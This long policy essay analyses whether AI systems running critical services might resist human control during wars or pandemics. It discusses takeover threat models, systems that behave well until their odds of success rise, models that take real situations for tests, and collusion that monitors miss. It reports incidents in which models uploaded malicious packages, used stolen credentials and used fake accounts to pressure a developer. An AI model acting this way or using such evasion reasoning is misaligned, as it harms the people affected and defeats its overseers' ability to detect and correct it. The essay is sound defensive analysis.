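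Carlsmith's *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025) explains why a coordinated AI takeover would be difficult. The systems would have to be able to coordinate, and they would have to prefer taking over together to other possible deals, including deals with people. They may well have different goals, particularly if rival companies trained them, and each gets less if it has to share power. A system that exposed a plot might also be more trusted and safer than one that joined it.

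A system's decision whether to seek power also depends on more than its odds of success. Carlsmith lists other factors: how satisfied the system is with carrying on as normal, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how bad it would find failure. A war could greatly improve the odds and still leave a system content with its work and unwilling to lie or kill.

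Loyal systems also make the others less likely to defect. If 60 percent of the systems in the coordination game would never defect, resistance under the original pay-offs succeeds only when it needs less than 10 percent of all systems to defect, instead of less than 25 percent. This is true even if the loyal systems just keep working. If they also help find and stop defectors, resistance needs a larger share of systems to succeed.

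This help would be most valuable when security teams are short-staffed. In a pandemic, a loyal AI monitor could read every log while half the team was ill. Christiano thought in 2019 that, even if alignment eventually failed, people would probably be able to build AI that helped defend them from other AI until quite late. Carl Shulman, another participant in that discussion, could imagine AI systems taking over some countries while other countries kept theirs under control. In that case, loyal AI might protect only part of the world.

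It is hard to know which AI systems are loyal. If a monitor has the same hidden flaw as the system it watches, giving it more authority adds to the power AI could use against people, rather than to people's ability to respond. Carlsmith warns that people who depend on powerful AI agents to check each other are in serious trouble if those agents team up, or if each defies human control separately. Some safeguards can use simpler tools. For example, a switch that physically cuts a network link has no goals, and an engineer can test it in a minute.

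### How many models run critical services

On the evidence so far, a crisis is more likely to make similar systems malfunction together than to set off a planned revolt by models from rival companies. Separate defections in response to the same cue fall between these two in likelihood and are the hardest to judge. A government could reduce some of this uncertainty by collecting data, starting with how many distinct models run its critical services.

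Suppose a country has ten such services, divided equally among the AI models they use. In a given crisis, each model has a 10 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, and taking down every service that uses it.

| Distinct models | At least five services fail | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 0.2% | One in 10 billion |

Adding a second model makes total failure much rarer, but nearly doubles the chance of losing at least half the services. Whether it helps depends on how many failures people could handle at once. The very small numbers in the lower rows are correct only if the models fail independently, which the experiments on shared errors give good reason to doubt. Counting product names isn't enough to establish independence, since two products might use the same underlying model or take updates from the same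 supplier.

A government would also need to know whether its AI systems can communicate unobserved and whether its monitors make the same mistakes as the systems they watch. Auditors can test for some of this in advance. *Colosseum* (2026), for example, gives cooperating agents a secret channel and examines whether auditors can detect collusion from the messages alone or also need to measure what the agents do.

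Some of the deciding facts on Ngo's list are harder to measure, such as what share of powerful systems are mostly aligned, how willing the rest are to take risks, and whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. He also thought AI systems would find it difficult to coordinate a catastrophe if each had about as much power as a company, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country. If he is right, a government should worry less about thousands of small agents than about two or three systems with authority over its freight, electricity and defence.

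## Judging what good behaviour in normal times shows about a crisis

Suppose a country has run its freight, power and hospitals on AI for ten years without trouble. Nearly all of that record comes from days when AI resistance would have failed. The crisis claim is about the few days when it might succeed, and the claim's fourth premise is that the record doesn't cover them.

How strongly a clean record suggests loyalty depends on how often disloyal systems give themselves away early. The earlier guess was a one-in-ten chance that the country's systems would resist if they could succeed. If disloyal systems behave perfectly until they can succeed, ten clean years leave that chance at one in ten, because loyal systems would have produced the same record. But if disloyal systems had a 20 percent chance of exposing themselves each year, ten clean years would cut the chance of resistance to about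 1.2 percent. Much of the dispute about good behaviour is about how likely disloyal systems are to expose themselves each year.

### A system that waits for better odds

A commenter on Boaz Barak's *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) described a system that never exposes itself early. The system's estimate of its own chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, as it gets smarter or acquires resources. It acts only when the estimate reaches a threshold that people don't know. If the threshold is 23 percent, the system behaves perfectly for 22 days and then commits fully to a takeover.

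The commenter then imagined a very cautious company that tricks the system into overestimating its chances by five percentage points. The system would act on day 18, when its real chance was only 18 percent, and the company would probably stop it. The company could run experiments on the system it had caught, but the commenter didn't know how the company would get from there to a system that stays cooperative when its chances are above 23 percent.

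A crisis makes this harder. Suppose the chance of success has been 5 percent for years, and a war raises it to 40 percent overnight. A system with a threshold between 10 and 40 percent would act that night if it recognised the change. The company's trick would not have caught it in peacetime, because adding five points would have exposed only systems with thresholds of 10 percent or less.

If thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, about 37 percent of the systems that had behaved well at 5 percent would act at 40 percent. Nobody knows the real range, and it could be much more reassuring. For example, the first set of pay-offs in the earlier coordination game gave a threshold of 75 percent, so a system with those pay-offs would not act during the war.

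The size of the jump also affects how much warning people get. If the chance of success rises slowly, the system with the lowest threshold acts first, when its chance is perhaps 6 percent, and almost always fails. People can then investigate the other systems while those are still waiting. If the chance leaps from 5 to 40 percent, every system with a threshold in between has a reason to act at the same time, and no earlier attempt by any of them has warned people.

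### Why Barak expects visible failures

Barak thinks such a patient system is very unlikely. He expects models to improve in many small steps, with no single "Game Day" that ends the practice period. Any tendency to act covertly should change gradually from one model to the next, so people could observe it long before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. To stay hidden, an early model would have to care only about taking over the world, identify with models that don't exist yet, and leave the takeover to one of them several generations later.

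Hiding intentions is also a skill, and Barak points out that current AI systems aren't perfect at anything. In his version of Yudkowsky and Soares's mock-dictator example, the co-worker starts as an intern, then manages a team, and later governs a real town and then a province. The co-worker would have to conceal his intentions flawlessly at every stage, while still making mistakes in everything else he did.

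The number of copies strengthens the argument. Barak notes that if many copies and several companies' models are in use, people might detect some of those that try to escape, even if every copy calculates its odds correctly. Hiding is harder still if copies also make mistakes. If a disloyal model misjudges its situation badly enough to act disloyally in one task out of 100,000, and its copies do a million tasks a day, they will act disloyally about ten times a day.

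Barak also objects to treating takeover as a single event. An AI system that already runs a decent-sized company could use the company to pursue its own goals now, and he doubts that it would keep hiding those goals so that a successor could take over later. If alignment fails, he expects the harm from AI to grow roughly exponentially, with many bad outcomes well before extinction.

He doesn't conclude that people are safe. They might explain the failures away, in which case humanity would have had many chances and missed them all. He also concedes that once AI models are deeply integrated into infrastructure, they could do an arbitrary amount of damage, quite possibly including extinction, if they all suddenly acted maliciously at the same time. He hopes that by then researchers will have strong ways to measure and monitor the risk. His concession is important because a crisis could be the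 shared cue that leads the models to act at once.

### Systems too capable to catch

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is less confident than Barak about later models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI that might be misaligned, agreed in a comment on Barak's post that researchers will probably be able to study AI systems that hide their intentions. But he thought this could easily go badly, because such systems try to avoid study, researchers may be very rushed, and there may be few different models to examine.

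He gave an example in which every disloyal system above some level of ability, X, can reliably wait undetected, while takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level, Y. The disloyal systems are also allies, so each is content to let a later one take over. Researchers could then study disloyalty only in systems below X, although their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. The systems they caught would also be unusual, because a system that has trouble hiding may differ in important ways from one that doesn't. Just below X, a method that seemed to remove disloyalty might only have made the system slightly better at hiding it.

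Greenblatt called this example relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible. He suggested that researchers could create disloyal systems whose goals are not allied, since these would be more willing to take risks or accept deals. Barak agreed that hidden aims and collusion are among the hardest things to study, but still expected useful results from current models, even if they show that the problem is getting worse and nobody has a good solution.

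Other participants disputed the assumption that failures would stay visible. Barak had cited a paper he co-wrote, which reported some covert behaviour in models. One of his co-authors replied that, as models get better at recognising tests and receive more safety training, the rate of observed misbehaviour will by default fall to zero and look like progress. The co-author added that companies will be tempted to train against the misbehaviour they see without fixing its cause. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, argued that tests catch some kinds of misalignment and miss others, so each generation of models could look better while the kinds that tests miss get worse.

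Barak expects disloyal systems to have a high yearly chance of exposing themselves in the earlier calculation, while Greenblatt describes how that chance could approach zero as they become more capable. Barak seems right about models that are bad at hiding their disloyalty. His argument is weaker in a crisis because it relies on gradual change, and a war can start suddenly.

### How much small crises can prove

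Simple statistics can show how much a clean record from floods, regional blackouts and other small crises would prove. If AI systems resist in a share p of crises, the chance of seeing no resistance in n independent crises is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the upper end of the range that a clean record leaves plausible, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

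The last column of the table uses the rate from the earlier shock model, one crisis every 20 months.

| Crises without resistance | Upper bound on the rate of resistance | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 8 years |
| 20 | 14% | 33 years |
| 300 | 1% | 500 years |

After five crises in which AI didn't resist human control, a country still couldn't rule out resistance in nearly half of similar crises. Even after 300 such crises, it couldn't rule out a 1 percent chance of resistance in each new one, which may be too high if resistance would be irreversible.

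These bounds are also too optimistic, because real crises are not independent trials. Suppose a country gets through twenty crises while using four successive models, and each model would resist either in all its crises or in none. The country has then made only four independent observations, so the upper bound is 53 percent instead of 14. Combining the records of many countries would quickly increase the number of crises, but it wouldn't help much if the countries all used the same few models.

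Crises also differ in size. In the shock model, only about three shocks in twenty would remove more than two-thirds of the starting margin. If only those three came close to giving AI systems a real chance to resist control, the upper bound would be 63 percent. Good behaviour in the other seventeen would be almost no evidence about a system with a high threshold, since it would have behaved well in them anyway.

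Models also change between crises, sometimes as sharply as OpenAI's did in hacking ability in 2026. A clean record from a crisis 20 months ago would mostly come from models that companies have since replaced, and the replacements might be either more or less trustworthy.

Small crises are much better evidence about malfunctions than about whether a system would resist human control. A freight system that copes with a flooded port can handle some strange inputs, which is useful to know even if it had no chance to resist. A government should therefore collect records of how its systems perform in small crises, but use them mainly to judge whether those systems will keep working.

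### Training that carries over, and training that doesn't

A good record in normal times would be better evidence of how a model would behave in a crisis if good behaviour reliably carried over to new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using *honeypots*, invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In others, it could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

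The researchers first trained an older Claude model on thousands of examples in which the AI resisted temptation in situations like the test. This cut misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Adding careful ethical reasoning to the examples cut it to about 3 percent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so it made the problem harder to detect and did little to solve it.

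The researchers got better results from quite different training, in which the model practised advising *users* who faced ethical dilemmas. It improved just as much on the honeypots with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and did better in a broader audit. In another experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

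These results are encouraging because good behaviour carried over to situations that the training never mentioned, and the improvements survived further training. But all the test situations were invented, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action by itself.

Their explanation of the original problem is also relevant to crises. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. They think that when it was given tools and a dilemma, it treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. A real war or pandemic would fill a model's inputs with similar drama. The idea that this would make the model behave worse is speculative, but developers could test it.

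*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly why a record of good behaviour can mislead. The researchers first trained two models on documents describing different sets of principles, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could still end up with different values. An observer who knew only about the shared training would have had no reason to expect the difference.

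*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, similarly warns that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Models also do more of their thinking without writing it down, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. If a model could silently weigh its chances of resisting human control, years of innocent written reasoning would be weak evidence that it had never done so.

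### Real situations that models take for tests

A model may also behave well because it thinks someone is testing it. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero on Anthropic's misalignment tests. The model had largely become much better at recognising tests, though the score made it look as if Anthropic had solved alignment.

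The incidents in which Claude models attacked real organisations during security tests are rarer evidence, because the models were told that a real situation was a simulation. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's systems. Early on, the model had written in its reasoning that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year as 2026.

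Anthropic later reran the model from various points in the incident with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the setting was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise them as real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

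Another case shows how easily people can read too much into one good decision. An internal research model stopped an attack by itself after identifying its target as real. In July, Anthropic thought this fitted a pattern of more advanced models behaving better, but cautioned that more tests were needed. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the incident, the model continued the attack most of the time. Anthropic now thinks the original decision to stop may have been luck.

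Newer models did better when Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, compared with 80 percent for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the setting was simulated, which was true this time, so they might have stopped if it had been real. But Mythos 5 also described its setting as simulated when it wasn't, so the statement alone isn't very reassuring.

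Outside testing has also left it unclear why newer models behave better. In a separate incident during AISI's test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they detected that they were being evaluated.

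None of this shows a model waiting for a crisis. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight in the four incidents it investigated. The incidents do show that models can misjudge whether their actions have real consequences. In a war, a model might mistake a real attack for an exercise and act recklessly because it thinks nothing is at stake. A disloyal model might mistake the attack for a trap and behave well, which would help people, but it would be unwise to rely on this.

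### Failed attempts as warnings

If AI systems misjudge situations this often, a disloyal one might well act too early and fail. A system could also attempt a takeover knowing that it would probably fail. One commenter on Barak's post suggested that a system with a 10 percent chance of success might try if it expected more powerful AI to replace it soon. Either attempt could give people a warning that they wouldn't get from a system that waited.

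The events of 2026 partly support Barak's prediction of growing failures. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, were widely active online in June, and hacked other companies in July. Kokotajlo had commented on Barak's post that he didn't expect to see an AI system scheme against its own company, take over its data centre or win its leaders' trust, and then cause more trouble before people caught it. He would have been more hopeful about learning from such incidents if he had expected several of them. The OpenAI incidents are at least a step towards the kind he described.

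But people were slow to notice. OpenAI disclosed the problem only in late July, and Yudkowsky and colleagues say it turned out in August to be much worse than the first announcements implied. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it found incidents dating back to April. Neither of the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic's tests before release hadn't indicated misalignment this severe, either.

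Once the companies knew, the warnings led to some improvements. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made within a month. By September it had also added tests for the behaviour it had missed, and new monitors that could reliably block such attacks. But another new monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated.

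This response came in peacetime, from a company with staff to spare and hundreds of millions of records to search. In a crisis, people would find it harder to tell defection from a software fault or a hacker's work. Suppose a war raises the real chance that defection succeeds to 20 percent, and a system that acts when it puts the chance at 23 percent or more believes it is 30 percent. The system acts, and fails 80 percent of the time. If people have a 50 percent chance of recognising the failure as defection and, if they do, a 50 percent chance of fixing the cause before the next crisis, they get a useful warning 20 percent of the time, which is no more often than the system succeeds.

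A failed attempt to resist control may reveal only the system's poor judgement, but the fix also has to address its willingness to resist. If developers retrain the system on the details of that attempt, they could repeat what Kutasov and colleagues saw with the honeypots, where the measured problem shrank but the wider one remained. The retrained system might even estimate its chances of success more accurately and wait longer before resisting, which would make its record in normal times look better than before.

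## Rehearsing a crisis

An exercise can test whether government staff would notice a misbehaving AI system during a crisis, decide to stop it, and do so in time. That measures part of the human capacity to respond, but the government would learn little about whether its AI systems would resist. It can't safely find out how they would act when resistance could succeed, because it would have to give them that chance.

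### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has run the best-documented exercises. Its "Day After" exercises put players in a government meeting just after something has gone badly wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario named Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025.

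Each run took two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The four groups had 50 members in total, 17 of them current or former government officials (seven at the most senior level) and 33 of them analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied a lot, as the third group had one official and eleven analysts and the fourth had only officials.

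In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide, and have begun taking control of factories. The agents don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

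The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. They considered an attack by China an act of war, to which the United States would need to respond by forestalling China in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would need to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. It could hardly do both, so the players wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. They also looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

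All four groups wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which machines were in use or most at risk. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors when choosing which infrastructure to unplug. They also wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the phone and internet links needed to organise any response.

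The players thought the country had neither a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems nor the means to carry one out. Many said an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. That judgment is partly a product of the script, because RAND decided how far the agents had spread before anyone could act. The lack of a plan is a more useful finding because it would matter in a milder scenario too.

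Some players in every group also wanted to develop and deploy AI quickly for cyberdefence, even though AI agents had just attacked the country in the second turn. They may well have been right, but their reaction is a small example of how officials under attack come to favour delegating to AI in an emergency.

The exercise is a weak test of whether people would notice misbehaving AI. In the second turn, the facilitator's team tells the players that AI agents are to blame, which somebody would have to work out in a real crisis. The results also don't include times for detecting or stopping anything, because RAND's notetakers recorded only which questions, capabilities and plans came up.

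### Other scenarios, and the exercises in Europe

Robot Insurgency is one of nine scenarios. RAND ran them 52 times in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, who works on the series. RAND later reported on its page *"Day After" AGI Games* that it had run hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants. In its biological scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This scenario looks closest to the pandemic case, but the exercises centred on people misusing AI to create viruses rather than on problems such as supervising a hospital's AI systems while half the engineers are ill.

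*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) reports the results of three exercises that RAND's European branch ran with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' government had funded and publicly backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared, and the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

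The officials had no agreed threshold for when a series of incidents becomes a national crisis, so they debated what they were facing instead of responding. They also couldn't assess the model themselves and had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them, which might have been biased. Both problems would probably be worse in a war or pandemic, when incidents have many possible causes and the developer's experts may be ill or out of reach. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product, and a ministry that had praised its freight AI for years would presumably find switching it off just as awkward.

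### The scenario that is missing

In these scenarios the crisis begins with AI. RAND designed its series this way to rehearse responses to new developments in the most advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario in which the crisis is the AI race itself. China launches a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within a year, and then an American company claims to have already built it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise that opened with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory.

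*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI company executives expect a large AI-related disaster, most likely a cyberattack, and that their planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. In April 2026 the US Army held an exercise with 14 cybersecurity executives that treated AI as the remedy for cyberattacks. The exercise aimed to speed up the adoption of AI agents for cyberdefence (*Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, 2026).

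In the crisis claim, AI systems that people already rely on start to behave differently during a shock that has some other cause. None of these exercises rehearses that. Players in an AI exercise are already looking for misbehaving AI, so the exercise is a poor test of whether people would notice it in another kind of crisis. Six weeks into a flu pandemic, a power company's staff would be preoccupied with sick colleagues and late deliveries, and could more easily overlook an AI system acting strangely.

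### What banks and software companies do

Bank regulators start from ordinary disruption and set a limit on it in advance. PYMNTS's *BoE Urges UK Payment Firms to Upgrade Operational Resilience* describes this limit, called an *impact tolerance*, as the amount of disruption a service could suffer before threatening financial stability. The Bank of England set the limit for British payments at the end of the day a payment is due. Its 2022 test supported an exception for cases where hurrying to meet the deadline would do more harm than missing it.

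In the 2024 test, firms modelled suspected, confirmed and prolonged cyberattacks, according to A&O Shearman's *PRA thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025). The test now under way covers the failure of a cloud provider, probably the closest scenario yet to losing an AI supplier. Findings are due in summer 2027, according to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page. Members of Parliament have called for stress tests specific to AI. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, replied that the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational testing. That could fill part of the gap, but only for financial services.

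Many of these tests take place on paper or in workshops. British regulators also require live attacks on banks' real systems, while American regulators rely more on discussion, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*.

Software companies go further and break their own systems on purpose, a method known as *fault injection* or chaos engineering. In the early 2010s Netflix built a program, Chaos Monkey, that switched off randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers were around to fix any problems. In these tests, engineers predict what should happen, break one thing, and compare the result with the prediction. They keep the damage small and stop if customers suffer.

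Google's disaster drills test its staff as well as its servers. Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, reported in 2012 that when one exercise cut off the company's headquarters, only one person found the right emergency conference call. In the next drill more than 100 people found it, but the line could hold only 40. In another exercise, a data centre on generator power had to buy diesel without the usual approvals from headquarters. Nobody there knew where to find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card. A discussion around a table would probably not have revealed these problems.

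### A worked exercise: three services in a pandemic

Suppose a region has the power company with the maintenance agent described earlier, a freight system that plans food deliveries, and a hospital system that assigns beds. The BIS, a bank for central banks, explains in *Cyber risk stress testing for banks* (2026) that regulators can test single firms or a whole system. This exercise should cover all three organisations, because testing the hospital alone would miss a fault it shares with the freight system.

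The organisers choose a flu pandemic in its sixth week because staff would be absent while AI services kept running, and because nobody could blame AI for a natural virus. They announce a two-day test of pandemic plans, and only a few controllers know that it also includes AI failures. If all the participants knew, they would watch the AI systems from the start, and the exercise would not measure how long they would normally take to detect a failure.

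Before the exercise, the organisers list every AI service that the three organisations use. For each one, they record the underlying model, the service's permissions, who may order a shutdown, who knows how to carry it out, and how staff would do the work without the service. The list will probably be incomplete, and one result of the exercise is how many missing services it reveals.

On the first morning, the controllers should send home people who would be hard to do without, such as the only engineer who has ever shut the freight system down, and forbid them to answer their phones. Removing a fixed percentage of staff would be a poor substitute. Losing a quarter of the earlier team of four engineers would always leave the three needed for a shutdown, but a real pandemic might keep two away at once. The controllers also put the staff messaging service and the main login server off limits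 for an afternoon.

The controllers then introduce problems by feeding false reports into copies of the screens that staff normally use, without making any real AI system misbehave.

| What staff see | The obvious explanation | Cause in the script |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer lorries go to two towns | Sick drivers | The freight system is ignoring an instruction about priorities |
| The maintenance agent copies backups at 3 a.m. | Extra emergency work | An engineer asked for the copies |
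| The hospital system lists full beds as free | Late data entry | A faulty update to a model that the freight system also uses |
| Repair crews get wrong addresses | A tired clerk | A tired clerk |

Two of the four problems pose no danger from AI. Without them, a team could get a perfect score by switching everything off at the first odd sign, which might kill patients in a real pandemic. The two genuine faults follow the pattern of the Bank of England's 2024 test, beginning as suspicions and becoming clearer and longer as the controllers release more evidence.

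The controllers take three measurements. *Time to detection* runs from the first false report until somebody records the AI system as a possible cause. *Time to shutdown* runs from then until the controllers confirm that the system could no longer act through any account, including with digital passes that are still valid. The third measurement is how much of each service the staff restore by hand, and how long that takes.

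This last part should include some real work, because people tend to overestimate how well they remember a manual procedure. For one morning, one depot plans its actual deliveries on paper while the freight system stays on standby. The organisers pick a quiet day and name somebody who can call off the test. If it goes well, they can try three depots next time, and later a whole day.

### The pass mark

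The region passes if staff restore every essential service to an agreed minimum level within that service's time limit, without relying on the suspect system. The organisers have to set the limits before the exercise, because afterwards everyone will be tempted to call whatever they achieved acceptable.

Suppose the two towns' shops hold enough food for 96 hours, and deliveries stop when the fault begins. Staff take 20 hours to suspect the freight system, 8 to shut it down and 60 to get enough lorries moving with paper plans. That is 88 hours, so they pass with 8 to spare. If detection takes 20 hours longer because the one person who would have spotted the pattern is at home, the total is 108 hours and the shelves are empty for 12 hours. An instant off switch would save only 8 hours, too few to prevent the shortage, but practising the paper system might save enough.

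Staff who are about to miss the limit could switch the suspect system back on. The controllers should count that as a failure, even if it gets the lorries moving quickly, because a late recovery can be safer than a rushed one. The Bank's exception follows the same reasoning. The controllers should also fail a team if it needlessly shuts down a healthy system and a service misses its limit as a result.

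Passing the exercise once proves little, since even five passes in a row would be compatible with failing up to 45 percent of similar exercises, by the calculation used earlier for small crises. Repeating the exercise with different people missing is more informative than repeating it with the same people missing, because it shows how much the result depended on who was there.

### How the results can mislead

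The response times measured in an exercise will usually be shorter than in a real crisis. The staff are rested, their families are safe, and they know the exercise will end soon. A scripted fault is also passive, while a defecting AI system might conceal what it has done or undo repairs. A failure is therefore easier to interpret than a pass. If rested staff can't stop a passive fault in time, they would be unlikely to stop an active opponent during a real pandemic, unless the script was much harsher than any plausible crisis.

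The organisers could make the opponent more realistic by hiring a *red team*, people who play the misbehaving system and respond to what the staff do. They could also give the part to a real AI model. They would learn something about the model's abilities from watching it play a rebel on request, but hardly anything about what it would choose to do. They might instead leave the real freight system running and watch whether it takes advantage of the apparent chaos. Bad behaviour would be an important warning, but good behaviour would prove as little as it does in a small crisis.

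Organisations can also learn to pass the exercise without gaining the skill it is meant to teach. If managers' careers depend on the result, the freight team will practise for missing lorries and be no better prepared for anything else, much as Anthropic's honeypot training had little effect outside the test. The controllers should change the faults each time and keep the script secret, including from AI systems. Otherwise, an office assistant that takes minutes and manages calendars could read a precise account of which engineers the region can't do without, which would be useful to a defecting system or an ordinary hacker.

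An exercise can leave the region less safe if a good result is used to justify cutting the night shift. But *Disciplining digital risk* (2026), a study of European cyber stress tests, found that scrutiny from supervisors can reduce banks' underinvestment in security. A regulator examined those banks' results, so a region that grades its own exercise might not get the same benefit.

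## Preparing so that people can still stop AI systems in a crisis

Training people to take over a service takes months, so a region that fails such an exercise can't fix the problem in the sixth week of a real pandemic. Time limits on emergency permissions apply only once a crisis has started, but somebody has to write them beforehand. These preparations cost money in years when nothing goes wrong.

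Much of the money would be well spent even if no AI system ever resisted human control. Jackson (*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, 2026) expects damaging AI accidents to become normal, because people are adding AI to systems so complex and tightly connected that nobody can foresee how their failures will combine. He argues that countries and firms that recover well from such accidents could overtake rivals that adopted AI sooner. His scenarios are hypothetical, but his argument gives a finance minister a reason to pay for spare capacity even if AI never defects.

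### People who can still do the work

"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the main difficulty. Designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, but they leave the operators the tasks the designers couldn't automate. The operators must watch for faults and take over when something goes wrong, and automation makes them worse at both. Manual skills fade without use, and people struggle to concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. By the time the operators have to take over, the process is probably behaving strangely, so they need more skill than when they ran it every day.

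Bainbridge also noticed that the operators of early automated plants had learned the work by hand, and that later operators would not have. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training, because they rarely need anyone to step in. Another of her points applies even more to AI. If a computer makes the decisions because it makes them better or faster than people do, people can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

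The remedy is regular practice. Suppose the company behind the freight system has ten planners who can route lorries on paper, and each does so one day a month. That takes 120 working days a year, a little more than half of one full-time job, and the company also bears the cost of late deliveries on those days. Employing ten people only as a backup would cost far more, so the company would probably give them other work, such as supervising the AI.

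Even with practice, the planners may not be able to do all of the AI system's work. If it plans 3,000 deliveries a day and they can manage 900, the company has to decide in advance which 900 matter most. The paper routes also go out of date whenever the AI reorganises the depots. The crisis may also take planners away, as when the army called up half the engineers in the opening example, so the company needs an agreement that some planners will stay. It can test these preparations by switching to paper on a day the planners didn't choose and counting the essential deliveries that arrive.

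### A second developer, and a limit on each system

Customers can lose access to an AI model suddenly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. Lawfare later reported that Anthropic restored them on 1 July. A hospital that relied on one of them for bed planning would have had to use an older model or a competitor's for those 19 days.

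A hospital with a tested model from a second developer could switch much faster, but it would have to connect and test everything twice, and the second model might be worse. Giving the second model a tenth of the real work all year keeps the connections working and reveals problems early. The arrangement fails if both models make the same mistakes, as they often do, or if both run in the same data centre or depend on the same login service. An auditor can look for these shared dependencies by tracing each service back to its developer, data centre and login provider, then test the backup by disconnecting the main model on a quiet day.

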